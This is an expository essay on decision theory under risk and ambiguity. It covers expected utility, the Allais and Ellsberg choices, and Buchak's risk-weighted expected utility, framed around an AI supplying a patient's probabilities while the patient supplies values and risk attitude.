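# Attitudes to risk and ambiguity when an AI supplies the beliefs and a person supplies the values

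## What does it mean to take beliefs from one party and values from another?

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know how things will turn out. Its standard account uses probabilities, which are how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is, and utilities, which are how much the chooser wants each outcome. The two are separate, so they can come from different people. A patient considering an operation, for example, usually gets the probabilities from a surgeon and supplies only the preferences. An AI system can take the surgeon's place. A common proposal for combining a knowledgeable AI with a human principal (the person or group that the choice is for) is to take the probabilities from the AI and the utilities from the human, a rule this report calls the split.

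Beliefs from an AI and values from a person are enough to determine a choice only if choices depend on nothing else. Several decision theorists hold that choices also depend on a person's attitude to risk, or to unclear probabilities, which is neither a belief about the world nor a desire for any outcome. If they are right, someone has to supply that attitude too.

### Probability, utility and expected utility

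In most of this literature, a probability is a degree of belief, so rain is probable for you to the extent that you are confident it will rain. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey tied degrees of belief to betting. Roughly, to believe something to degree 1/3 is to be willing to bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. Utility is a number for how much a person prefers an outcome. It is not money, and it need not be selfish, since a person can put a high utility on a stranger's recovery.

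The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(option) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

According to expected utility theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If carrying it were instead worth 4, a dry walk without it 8 and a soaking 2, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving it would have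 an expected utility of 4.4, and the walker should leave it at home. The right choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a way to measure how much more a person values one outcome than another. Stefánsson illustrates it with fruit in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. They can choose either a banana for sure or a lottery that gives an apple with some probability and a citrus fruit otherwise. If they are indifferent when the probability of an apple is 0.75, the value they place on a banana is three quarters of the way from that of a citrus fruit to that of an apple. The method assumes that the person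 weighs lotteries by expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, but Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in 1954. He proved that if a person's preferences among uncertain options satisfy certain axioms, they can be represented as maximising expected utility with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. So if someone obeys the axioms, an observer can separate their beliefs from their values using only their choices.

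### The patient, the AI and the sum

A patient must choose between medication and surgery. Medication is certain to give a result with utility 50. Surgery gives 100 if it works and 0 if it does not. An AI estimates the chance of success at 0.6. The expected utility of surgery is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, compared with 50 for medication. According to expected utility theory, the patient should therefore choose surgery.

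Each term in that sum multiplies a belief by a value. The 0.6 comes from the AI, the 100 and the 0 come from the patient, and neither needs to know how the other arrived at a figure. If the patient had privately guessed 0.4, surgery would be worth 40 on that guess, which is less than medication. Replacing the guess with the AI's 0.6 changes the recommendation but none of the utilities. More generally, the patient's utilities set the threshold above which surgery is the better option, here a 0.5 chance of success, and the AI's probability determines which side of it the case falls on.

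The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the companion entry on rivals to expected utility, lists three components of expected utility theory: a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them. When an AI supplies the beliefs and a person supplies the values, the probabilities come from the AI and the utilities from the person. Nobody has to decide whose combining norm to use if both use the same one, as all expected utility maximisers do.

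This separation is a large part of the theory's appeal in practice. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, points out that when experts, officials and the public all contribute to a decision, scientists can be responsible for the probabilities, while the utilities should be those of the policy makers or of society. Probabilities also give the parties a common language. If an expert puts the chance of a major natural disaster in New York within twenty years at 20%, a policy maker can in theory understand exactly what the expert meant. Hill grants that facts and values are harder to separate in practice than the formula suggests, and that people often misunderstand reported probabilities. Still, Hill thinks that any account of uncertainty fit for real decisions should achieve the separation at least in theory.

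For patients the rationale is much the same and perhaps stronger, since they will live with the result and usually have no independent way to estimate its chances. Stefánsson imagines a patient who learns that a certain operation succeeded for 99% of a million physiologically similar people. The true probability for this patient may be unknowable, but the patient can still reasonably act as if it were 99%, and so take the belief from the record.

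Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, apply this division of labour to AI. They interpret recent progress in AI as better prediction, and use "judgment" to mean determining payoffs. In their model, as in the patient's problem, the choice is between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Judgment takes effort, because someone has to work out the payoff in each possible state. They find that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, so better forecasts make it more worthwhile to work out what one wants.

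Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, doubt that probabilities and payoffs are enough for an AI that acts on someone's behalf. In their example, Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner. Both value a meal at restaurant A, which takes no reservations, at more than twice a meal at restaurant B, which does. Both put their chance of a table at A at about 50%. Nate chooses to try A, and Kate books B. If failing to get a table counts as zero, A has the higher expected utility for both of them, so an assistant that used only those probabilities and values would send Kate to A, even though she would not have taken that risk herself.

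### Risk aversion within expected utility

Expected utility theory can often explain caution. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper would be foolish to, because each further ducat is worth less to a person the more that person already has. Utility plotted against money is then a curve that flattens as it rises, which economists call concave. Within expected utility theory, being risk averse about money is the same thing as having a concave utility curve for money.

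The same holds for years of life. Suppose successful surgery gives the patient twenty more years, medication ten, and failed surgery none. If every year counts equally, medication is worth 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, as in the original case. If later years count for less, so that utility grows with the square root of the years, medication is worth about 71, which is more than surgery's 60. The split works well for this patient because the utilities the patient supplies already reflect the caution.

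But some people are cautious without any such curve, or at least they insist that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to a coin-flip between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys the first several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. An expected utility theorist has to explain both preferences with the same flattening curve, although that curve misstates how much the tolerant drinker values a second cup. Stefánsson gives a parallel case about money. Two people both say that going from £0 to £50 matters as much to them as going from £50 to £100. Offered an even chance of winning or losing £100, one is eager and the other refuses, and both say the difference comes from their attitudes to taking risks.

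Now suppose that the patient is like the tolerant coffee drinker: every year counts the same, the utilities really are 100, 50 and 0, the AI's 0.6 is beyond dispute, and the patient still wants the medication. Many economists have replied to such cases that utilities only summarise choices. If the patient turns down a 0.6 chance of full success in favour of medication, then medication has a utility of at least 60, whatever the patient claims, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method would give such a number. That may be good enough for predicting choices, but it looks worse for giving advice. Stefánsson reports an objection from several philosophers of economics: you can't recommend an option on the ground that it maximises expected utility unless the utilities exist before the choice and independently of it. This applies to an AI adviser, which needs the patient's utilities before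 the patient decides about surgery. If it infers them from other gambles, they may reflect the patient's caution about those gambles, even though the odds of surgery are quite different.

A further difficulty is that a utility curve that bends enough to explain caution over small bets implies absurd caution over large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum. Caution over small bets is common. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues review, the top prize in the low-stakes version was $3.85, and across all the conditions between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse. Those percentages alone do not refute expected utility, since a concave curve fits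 any one such choice, but Rabin's theorem makes the curve an implausible explanation.

### The Allais choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published choices that no assignment of utilities can explain, however odd the person's tastes. So even if people who claim to value every unit equally are wrong about their own tastes, that mistake can't explain these choices. The standard version can be described as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

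| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. Most prefer A, the certain million, and most prefer D. Write u for the utility of a prize. The last 89 tickets pay the same under A as under B, so they cancel, and anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers A must have

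0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0).

They also cancel between C and D, but preferring D requires the reverse inequality, so no utility curve satisfies both.

Under the independence axiom, when two options share the same chance of the same outcome, the shared part should make no difference to which is better. People who choose A and D apparently let it make a difference. A single losing ticket spoils a certainty when the 89 shared tickets all pay, but hardly registers when those 89 already lose. Savage made the Allais choices himself, then decided on reflection that they were a mistake and changed his mind. Other theorists think the choices are rational, and some explain them by a rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite studies that found the same pattern in economic and healthcare choices.

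### Ellsberg's urns

In the Allais choices, everybody knows the probabilities. Economists, following Frank Knight, call this risk. For example, a gambler at a European roulette wheel knows that the chance of the number 5 is 1/37. The term also covers cases where a person judges the probabilities precisely and is content to act on them. Uncertainty is called ambiguity when people don't know the probabilities and can't judge them precisely. Someone who bets on a football match usually faces ambiguity, because the result may depend on an injury or a red card whose chance nobody can state with confidence.

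Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that this difference affects choice. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between winning $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. The most common answers are red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. People who answer this way choose the bets whose probabilities they know, 1/3 and 2/3. No probability function can represent both preferences, because in Savage's theory the first implies that the person thinks red more probable than black, and the second implies that they think black more probable than red.

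A simpler version uses two urns of 100 balls, one with exactly 50 red and 50 black, the other with red and black in an unknown ratio. Many people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour pays. This preference cannot come from thinking both colours more probable in the known urn, since the two probabilities must add up to 1 in each urn. Drawing a sample of one red ball and one black ball from the unknown urn made little difference to people's preferences. A minority preferred the unknown urn, which conflicts with Savage's axioms just as much.

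Ellsberg put these problems to colleagues, including leading theorists, and asked them to reconsider their answers in light of the axioms. Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them and felt guilty about it. Others, this time including Savage, broke them and stood by their answers. This informal survey doesn't show how common the pattern is, though later laboratory experiments found it regularly. It does show that sophisticated people can see the conflict clearly and still not want to give up their choices. Ellsberg thought they were responding to the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of their information, as well as to how desirable the prizes were and how likely each colour was.

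The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bettor who knows that the players in one tennis match are very evenly matched and knows nothing about the players in another. The bettor assigns each player in both matches a probability of one half, yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first match. An AI's forecasts can differ in the same way. It might base a 0.6 chance of recovery on a million similar operations, or piece it together from a few conflicting reports. Both forecasts enter the patient's expected-utility calculation as the same number, but a patient who values recovery equally in both cases might be willing to act on the first and not the second.

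Taking beliefs from an AI and values from a patient leaves out the patient's attitude to risk or ambiguity. One question is whether the split is still well defined for patients with such an attitude. It is only if the attitude can be separated from their beliefs and values cleanly enough for the AI's probabilities to replace their own without changing the rest. Another question is whether the patient, the AI or its developer should set the attitude.

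## What do rank-dependent and risk-weighted theories add?

In addition to probability and utility, rank-dependent theories of choice use a function that determines how much an option's better outcomes count, given how likely they are. They are called rank-dependent because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the option's possible outcomes as well as on its probability. With this function, the patient who counts every year of life equally and accepts the AI's 0.6 can still want the medication without misstating any utility.

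### Starting from the worst outcome

One way to reach surgery's expected utility of 60 is to start from the worst result. Surgery guarantees at least 0 and offers a 0.6 chance of 100 more, so it is worth 0 + 0.6 × 100. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), which draws on the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, keeps this order of calculation but multiplies the possible gain by a function of its probability:

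value = worst utility + r(p) × (better utility − worst utility)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function, which equals 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

Buchak's usual example of a cautious person has r(p) = p². For such a patient, surgery is worth 0.6² × 100 = 36, less than the medication's 50. The patient will switch to surgery only when p² exceeds 0.5, which requires a chance of success above about 0.707. A patient who maximises expected utility switches at 0.5, and a more adventurous patient with r(p) = √p switches at 0.25.

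With more than two outcomes, the calculation climbs one step at a time. Rank the utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as uᵢ. The risk-weighted expected utility is then

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Buchak's example is a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. It pays at least $1 for certain, at least $2 with probability 1/2 and $4 with probability 1/4. If each dollar counts equally, its expected utility is 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 2. Squaring these last two probabilities reduces the gamble's value to 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375.

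With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value of a gamble equals the average of the worse result from two independent draws. This is because if one draw reaches a given level with probability P, both do with probability P². A patient with this function therefore values one operation as an expected utility maximiser would value the worse result of two independent operations. Two operations both succeed with probability 0.36, which again gives 36.

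In that calculation, failure gets a decision weight of 0.64, more than the 0.4 probability the patient accepts, because it is the worse outcome. In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of the book, Ahmed shows how this weighting affects a coin flip that wins or loses $1. Someone with r(p) = p² who values each cent equally would pay up to 50 cents to avoid the flip. They would find it acceptable if the loss were 67 cents smaller or the prize $2 larger.

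In this theory, a person avoids risk if r(p) is below p for every probability between 0 and 1. Any strictly convex r, a curve that steepens as p rises, has this property. Such an r also makes an extra percentage point of probability more valuable the closer the outcome already is to certain. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, another review of the book, uses the opposite label and calls a concave r risk-averse. But the cautious chooser in the review's example squares the probabilities, which makes r convex.

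### From Quiggin and Yaari to Buchak

The mathematics is older than Buchak's work. Quiggin's *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982) introduced rank-dependent weights for choices with known probabilities, and Quiggin and Wakker's *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (1994) settled doubts about the proof by slightly changing the axioms. In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), Yaari wanted to separate a person's attitude to risk from their attitude to wealth. The dual theory is the opposite extreme from expected utility, because every dollar counts equally and all aversion to risk comes from the weights.

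Around the same time, David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed a related theory that attaches weights directly to events. It doesn't need probabilities, which suits ambiguity. But as Buchak points out, a single weight then reflects both belief and caution. If a patient gives little weight to the success of an operation, the weight doesn't show how much of this is doubt about the surgeon and how much is reluctance to gamble. An AI meant to correct only the doubt could not identify which part of the weight to replace.

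Buchak's version applies r to the person's own degrees of belief, which keeps belief separate from caution. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes it as formally identical to Quiggin's theory of how people choose, but with a normative reading, as a theory of how they may rationally choose.

Buchak's normative argument is that people who want to pursue their ends well must settle more than how good each end is and how likely each action is to achieve it. They must also decide whether to make sure of something fairly good or keep the chance of something much better. Expected utility theory assumes that there is one correct answer, which is to choose the action with the highest average utility. Buchak thinks rationality permits many answers, just as it permits people to want different things.

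Buchak says that r measures how a person arranges the pursuit of their aims. On this view r is neither a belief nor a desire, because it describes neither how the world is nor how it should be. A cautious patient need not expect the operation to go badly or want there to be less risk in the world. Not everyone accepts this classification. Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can capture the same preferences, but Buchak denies this in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

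### The Allais choices again

The Allais choices fit the new formula easily. Recall that most people prefer the certain $1 million (A) to gamble B, and a 10% chance of $5 million (D) to an 11% chance of $1 million (C). Let $0 be worth 0, $1 million worth 1 and $5 million worth U. With r(p) = p², the values are

A = 1
B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (U − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 × (U − 1)
C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
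D = 0.10² × U = 0.01 × U

D beats C if U is more than 1.21, and A beats B if U is less than 2.99. So anyone with this risk function will make the usual choices as long as $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to them as $1 million.

The explanation is that one losing ticket matters more when it removes certainty. Going from a certain million to a 99% chance of one reduces the weight on the million by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Going from an 11% chance to a 10% chance reduces it by only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. For an expected utility maximiser, the reduction is 0.01 both times. Any risk function that produces the Allais pattern must make the first reduction larger than the second, so this comparison is close to a direct test for the taste for certainty the theory is meant to describe.

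### Separating belief, utility and risk attitude

If someone's preferences satisfy the seven axioms of Buchak's representation theorem, they maximise risk-weighted expected utility with exactly one probability function, exactly one risk function r, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. This uniqueness makes the split between beliefs and values well defined. If several combinations of probability, utility and r fitted the same preferences, "replace the patient's probabilities" would mean something different for each combination.

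The theorem works by comparing trade-offs. Take a person who values each dollar equally and for whom r(1/2) = 1/3, and let a fair coin settle each of these bets, which Buchak uses to explain the axioms:

| First bet (heads / tails) | Value | Second bet (heads / tails) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $150 | 56.7 | $0 / $170 | 56.7 |
| $110 / $150 | 123.3 | $100 / $170 | 123.3 |
| $10 / $50 | 23.3 | $0 / $70 | 23.3 |
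| $110 / $50 | 70 | $100 / $70 | 80 |

In every row, the first bet pays $10 more on heads and $20 less on tails than the second. When heads is the worse side, this person is indifferent between the two bets. In the last row, tails is the worse side, and the person prefers the second bet. This pattern violates an axiom of expected utility theory, under which a person who is indifferent to a trade-off in some bets must be indifferent to it in all bets. Buchak's weaker axiom requires consistency only among bets that rank the events in the same order, which is still enough to measure utility. The first two rows show that going from $0 to $10 matters as much to this person as going from $100 to $110.

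Another axiom rules out the possibility that the person thinks a side of the coin is more likely to come up when it pays badly. If someone would rather have the better prize on one event than on another, they must keep that preference whatever the prizes are and whatever happens otherwise. The person in the table doesn't mind whether a $100 prize is on heads or on tails, so heads and tails must each have a probability of 1/2, even though the worse side always gets two thirds of the weight. Once the probabilities and utilities are known, r is the distortion that remains in the weights.

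The split therefore has three parts: the AI's probability p replaces the patient's, while the patient's utilities u and risk function r stay the same. With r(p) = p², surgery is worth 16 on the patient's own guess of 0.4 and 36 on the AI's estimate of 0.6. If the AI's estimate rose to 0.8, surgery would be worth 64, and the patient should have it.

Keeping r separate also prevents an AI from mistaking caution for a liking for medication, which it could easily do. Suppose the patient switches to surgery when its chance of success reaches 0.707. An AI that assumes expected utility will conclude that medication has a utility of 70.7, and it will predict this choice correctly. Now add a new treatment with equal chances of medication's result and a full success, and let surgery's chance of success be 0.82. With utilities of 70.7 and 100, the AI will value the new treatment at about 85 and surgery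 at 82, and recommend the new treatment. But the patient's actual utilities and r put the new treatment at 50 + 0.25 × 50 = 62.5 and surgery at 0.82² × 100, which is about 67, so the AI should have recommended surgery.

As Briggs notes, the theorem inherits several weaknesses of Savage's framework, including the requirement that people have preferences over an implausibly large range of options. Expected utility theorists who rely on Savage have the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer their theory. But it does mean that showing r is unique in principle leaves us some way from knowing a particular patient's r.

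### Does one risk function fit all of a person's choices?

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, admires Buchak's theory but questions why a person should have the same risk function, r, for every gamble. He compares two gambles with the same probabilities. In one, a person wins or loses 10 units of utility, about the value of an unexpected $100. In the other, the person wins or loses a billion units, where losing is something like slow death by torture. Since the stakes are already in units of utility, the curvature of the utility function can't explain any extra caution about the second gamble, and Buchak's theory requires r to be the same for both. Armendt likens this to a state that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, provided they do so in the same way every time.

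Gains and losses raise a similar difficulty. People tend to prefer a sure $490 to an even chance of winning $1,000, but would rather take an even chance of losing $1,000 than lose $490 for sure. If every dollar counts equally, the first preference requires r(1/2) to be below 0.49 and the second requires it to be above 0.51. Armendt accepts that people often irrationally shift the line between gains and losses when a problem is reworded, but doubts that treating gains and losses differently is always a mistake.

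Armendt reports that Buchak answers by appealing to the axiom that a person can compare any two gambles. If different norms governed different kinds of gamble, it would be hard to explain how a person could compare those gambles. Armendt replies that comparability doesn't seem to fully explain the single r, and that a person can be more cautious in some regions than in others without having several norms.

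The reply has some force, since a single rule can take the size of the stakes into account. This would be only a limited problem for the split, though. An AI could still replace p and leave the patient's caution alone, even if that caution varied with the stakes. But it could not learn the patient's r from dinner reservations or small bets and then apply it to surgery.

Armendt also weakens one of the arguments for abandoning expected utility. Rabin's theorem assumes that the person would refuse the small bet at a wide range of wealth levels. Armendt might refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 today but would accept it with $100,000 more in the bank, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone with those preferences. The argument from the Allais choices doesn't depend on this assumption, so it supports r more securely.

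### Background risk

Thoma and Weisberg (2017) question even that support in *Risk writ large*. Even a sure million dollars is a gamble, because its owner may still fall ill, lose it in a lawsuit or be unhappy for other reasons. Under expected utility, one can treat all the lives that might follow a prize as a single outcome with their average utility and get the same answer. Under risk-weighting, combining outcomes can change the answer. With r(p) = p², for example, a gamble with equal chances of utility 0, 1 and 2 is worth 5/9. If the two lower outcomes are combined into one at their own risk-weighted value, 1/4, the gamble is worth only 4/9. Buchak therefore applies the theory only to complete outcomes, which leave nothing that matters to the person undecided.

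Thoma and Weisberg applied this approach to the Allais choices, giving $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and spreading the possible lives after each prize in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², B then beats A by 0.900 to 0.887, while D still beats C. An expected utility maximiser could also choose B and D, so the theory no longer explains the usual choices of A and D. Other powers of p did not restore the usual choices at that standard deviation. Powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 did so with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the person would then have to see less than one chance in 10²³ that a life with the million would turn out no better than the life they expected without it. Thoma and Weisberg also find such risk functions too cautious to be typical. Even with r(p) = p², which is less cautious, a person would refuse an even chance of losing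 $100 or winning $299.

The patient's choice shows the same effect. Let failure, medication and success each stand for a bell curve of possible later lives, centred on 0, 50 and 100. If the standard deviation is 20, medication is worth about 39 and surgery about 30, so the gap shrinks from 14 to about 9. If it is 80, surgery is worth more than medication, at 6.9 against 4.9. The order changes at a standard deviation of roughly 60, which is large given that failure and full success are only 100 apart. So r can still matter when one decision is large compared with everything else that might happen to a person. For smaller decisions, uncertainty about the rest of life may leave r with little effect.

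One of Buchak's two replies in *Replies to Commentators* (2017) is that the model is unrealistic. Five million dollars may be worth only 1.3 times as much as one million, and the bell curves should be lopsided, because a million makes a bad life much less likely but doesn't rule it out. With both changes, r(p) = p² gives the Allais pattern with a spread of up to 0.17. However, 0.17 is the scale parameter of the lopsided curve, and a lopsided curve is narrower than a symmetric one with the same scale parameter. Its standard deviation is about 0.106, barely more than the 0.1 that Thoma and Weisberg found implausible.

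Buchak's other, more convincing reply is that people who answer the Allais questions take them at face value, as they would any thought experiment, and treat the million as a sure good. Their reasoning then makes sense, and the theory captures it. Some evidence suggests that people do find this reasoning attractive. In a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, 40% of subjects in one experiment made the Allais choices, but 80% picked the argument for those choices when they saw it beside the argument against. In a second experiment, which described the options more qualitatively, only half picked it. Adam Oliver found the Allais pattern in 14 of 38 people who chose between health outcomes, which are less obviously a mere means to something else than money is. Only seven of the 14 gave reasons for both choices. Two of them seemed to give more weight to worse outcomes, two seemed to shift the baseline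 from which they counted losses, and three seemed to do some of each. James Joyce, another critic of the theory, thinks the shifting baseline is enough to explain the Allais choices. Seven people are too few to settle that, but their reasons do suggest that some preferences that look like a risk attitude have another source.

This defence leaves open how often r should change anyone's decision. Thoma and Weisberg point out that Buchak accepts that, on some plausible assumptions, maximising expected utility and maximising risk-weighted expected utility lead to nearly the same choices once all the background risk is included. They conclude that ordinary expected utility would be the better rule of thumb. Background risk also makes it harder to have the AI supply the beliefs and the patient supply the values. A patient who gives "successful surgery" a utility of 100 is probably averaging over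 many ways their life could go afterwards, weighted by their own beliefs about how likely each one is. To separate the two, the AI would have to forecast those possible lives and the patient would have to value each one. Buchak grants that risk-weighting requires more information but counts this in its favour, because the extra information matters to the decision.

### Planning ahead, and infinite caution

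The value of a treatment can also depend on when the patient chooses it. Suppose the patient has a 10% chance of needing treatment, and otherwise the result is 50 whatever they choose. Surgery now has a 0.8 chance of success. Once the need for treatment is certain, a patient with r(p) = p² prefers surgery, by 64 to 50. If the same patient has to commit beforehand, they prefer medication, by 50 to about 48, because surgery would add a small chance of 0 to an otherwise safe prospect. Ahmed objects to such reversals, which can even lead a person to refuse free information. Ahmed thinks a plan must be better if it is at least as good whether or not the need arises, and better if it does. Buchak applies that principle only to fully specified outcomes, so it doesn't favour surgery here, because surgery is worse than medication if it fails. An AI adviser would at least have to know whether to apply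 the patient's r before or after the need for treatment is known.

A very cautious person might care about the worst outcome above everything else. The standard way to represent this is to set r(p) to 0 for every p below 1, but then only the worst outcome counts, so an operation that succeeds 90% of the time is no better than one that succeeds 60% of the time if both can fail completely. Easwaran fixes this by letting the weights go to infinity instead of stopping at 1. Scaling them up to a larger finite maximum would not change any preferences. One function that goes to infinity is −log(1 − p). With this function, the patient compares worst outcomes first and so always prefers medication to an operation that might fail, however unlikely failure is. But between operations with the same worst outcome, the patient still prefers the one with the better chance of success.

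Easwaran's rule violates the two of Buchak's axioms that keep any outcome from having infinite weight. It also allows risk functions that give infinite weight to both the best and the worst outcomes. With such a function, the rule can't rank an option with the better best outcome against one with the better worst outcome. Surgery and medication are such a pair. For a patient with that attitude to risk, the AI's probabilities and the patient's utilities and risk function would all be definite, but they wouldn't determine which treatment to choose.

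## Can the extra attitude be counted as a desire or a belief after all?

The split needs a third part only if an attitude to risk is neither a desire nor a belief. If it is a kind of desire, the patient already supplies it along with the utilities. If it is a kind of belief, the AI should supply it along with the probabilities. Buchak thinks it is neither, but several philosophers have tried to fit it into utility. Cautious people can also seem simply pessimistic about their chances, which would make their attitude a kind of belief.

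### Writing the risk into the outcomes

One way to move caution into the utilities is to describe the outcomes more finely. Recovering after a risky operation then counts as a different outcome from recovering for certain, and the patient may value the two differently. Richard Pettigrew's *Buchak on risk and rationality III* shows that utilities for these finer outcomes can reproduce every preference that Buchak's theory allows.

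The method is to divide each outcome's decision weight by its probability and multiply the outcome's utility by the result. For surgery, with a 0.6 chance of success and r(p) = p², success has a decision weight of 0.36 and failure has 0.64. The factors are 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 for success and 0.64/0.4 = 1.6 for failure. Success through surgery then has an adjusted utility of 0.6 × 100 = 60, and failure has 1.6 × 0 = 0. The expected utility of surgery is now 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 = 36, which equals its risk-weighted value. Medication is certain, so its factor is 1 and its utility stays at 50.

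The same steps work for any option, because they only regroup the terms of Buchak's formula. Buchak had considered a similar method and found it inconsistent, because when two outcomes have the same utility, their factors depend on which is ranked first. Pettigrew pools such outcomes before calculating the factor, and Buchak accepts that this solves the problem.

Pettigrew wants to keep expected utility because he thinks the value a person puts on an option should be an estimate of the utility it will produce. Suppose a fair coin settles two bets. One is worth 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and the other is the reverse. A third option is worth 50 for certain. An expected utility maximiser values all three at 50, while someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values the bets at 25 each and the third option at 50. If error is the squared distance between an option's estimated value and what it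 yields, the first person's errors add up to 5,000 and the second's to 6,250, whichever way the coin lands. Buchak replies that the second person's estimates are worse as a set, but that they don't lead that person to choose an option that is worse however the coin lands. So the argument matters only to those who think the number used to rank an option must estimate the utility it will produce.

Redescribing outcomes without restriction can make it impossible to separate a person's probabilities from their utilities. If "success through surgery" is an outcome of surgery alone, its utility is used only in calculating the value of surgery. A value of 36 could then come from a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 60, or from a probability of 0.9 and a utility of 40. An AI could not replace the patient's probability without knowing which pair was right. Pettigrew prevents this by requiring each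 new utility to equal the utility of getting the same result for certain, multiplied by its factor. Preferences that satisfy Buchak's axioms then determine a single probability function again.

Buchak also objected that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, and that "success through surgery" mixes the two. Pettigrew replies with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone thinks a prisoner's death is worse if they cause it themselves than if a firing squad does. This is not irrational. The person can be thought of as starting with the badness of the death and adjusting for who caused it. Pettigrew's patient similarly starts with the value of a guaranteed recovery and adjusts for the risk. The reply shows that it can be rational to care how an outcome came about, but not that cautious people generally do care.

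A more damaging objection from Buchak concerns the zero point of utility, which is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every utility should change nothing that matters, but it changes the order of the redescribed outcomes:

| Result of surgery | Original utility | Redescribed | Original utility + 100 | Redescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100 | 60 | 200 | 120 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 100 | 160 |

Surgery is worth 14 less than medication on both scales, so the patient's preferences between treatments are the same. But on the second scale a failed operation has a higher utility than either a successful one or medication at 150. If the patient would rather the operation succeeded, these numbers do not reliably represent that wish. Buchak calls the new utility "a muddle" of two attitudes.

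The muddle would cause trouble as soon as an AI revised the probabilities. With r(p) = p², success through surgery has a redescribed utility of 100 × p, so a patient who guesses that the chance of success is 0.4 would report a utility of 40. If the AI then finds that the chance is 0.8, it will multiply 0.8 by 40, get 32, and recommend medication. But once the patient accepts the new probability, surgery is worth 64 to them, so they should have it. To give the right advice, the AI must discard the reported 40 and calculate a new utility from the patient's r. Somebody therefore still has to supply r, even though redescription has moved it into the utility.

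### Regret, disappointment and the Allais choices

Other redescriptions appeal to feelings. In the Allais choices, for example, someone who gives up a certain million and then draws the losing ticket may feel regret. Someone who draws the same ticket in the second choice would probably have won nothing anyway, and may feel much less regret. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, the usual choices no longer violate independence.

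In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object that redescribing the outcomes saves the axiom only trivially, because the axiom then no longer applies to the choices and so doesn't explain them. The redescription is also incomplete, because a person who takes the safe million may regret missing the five million.

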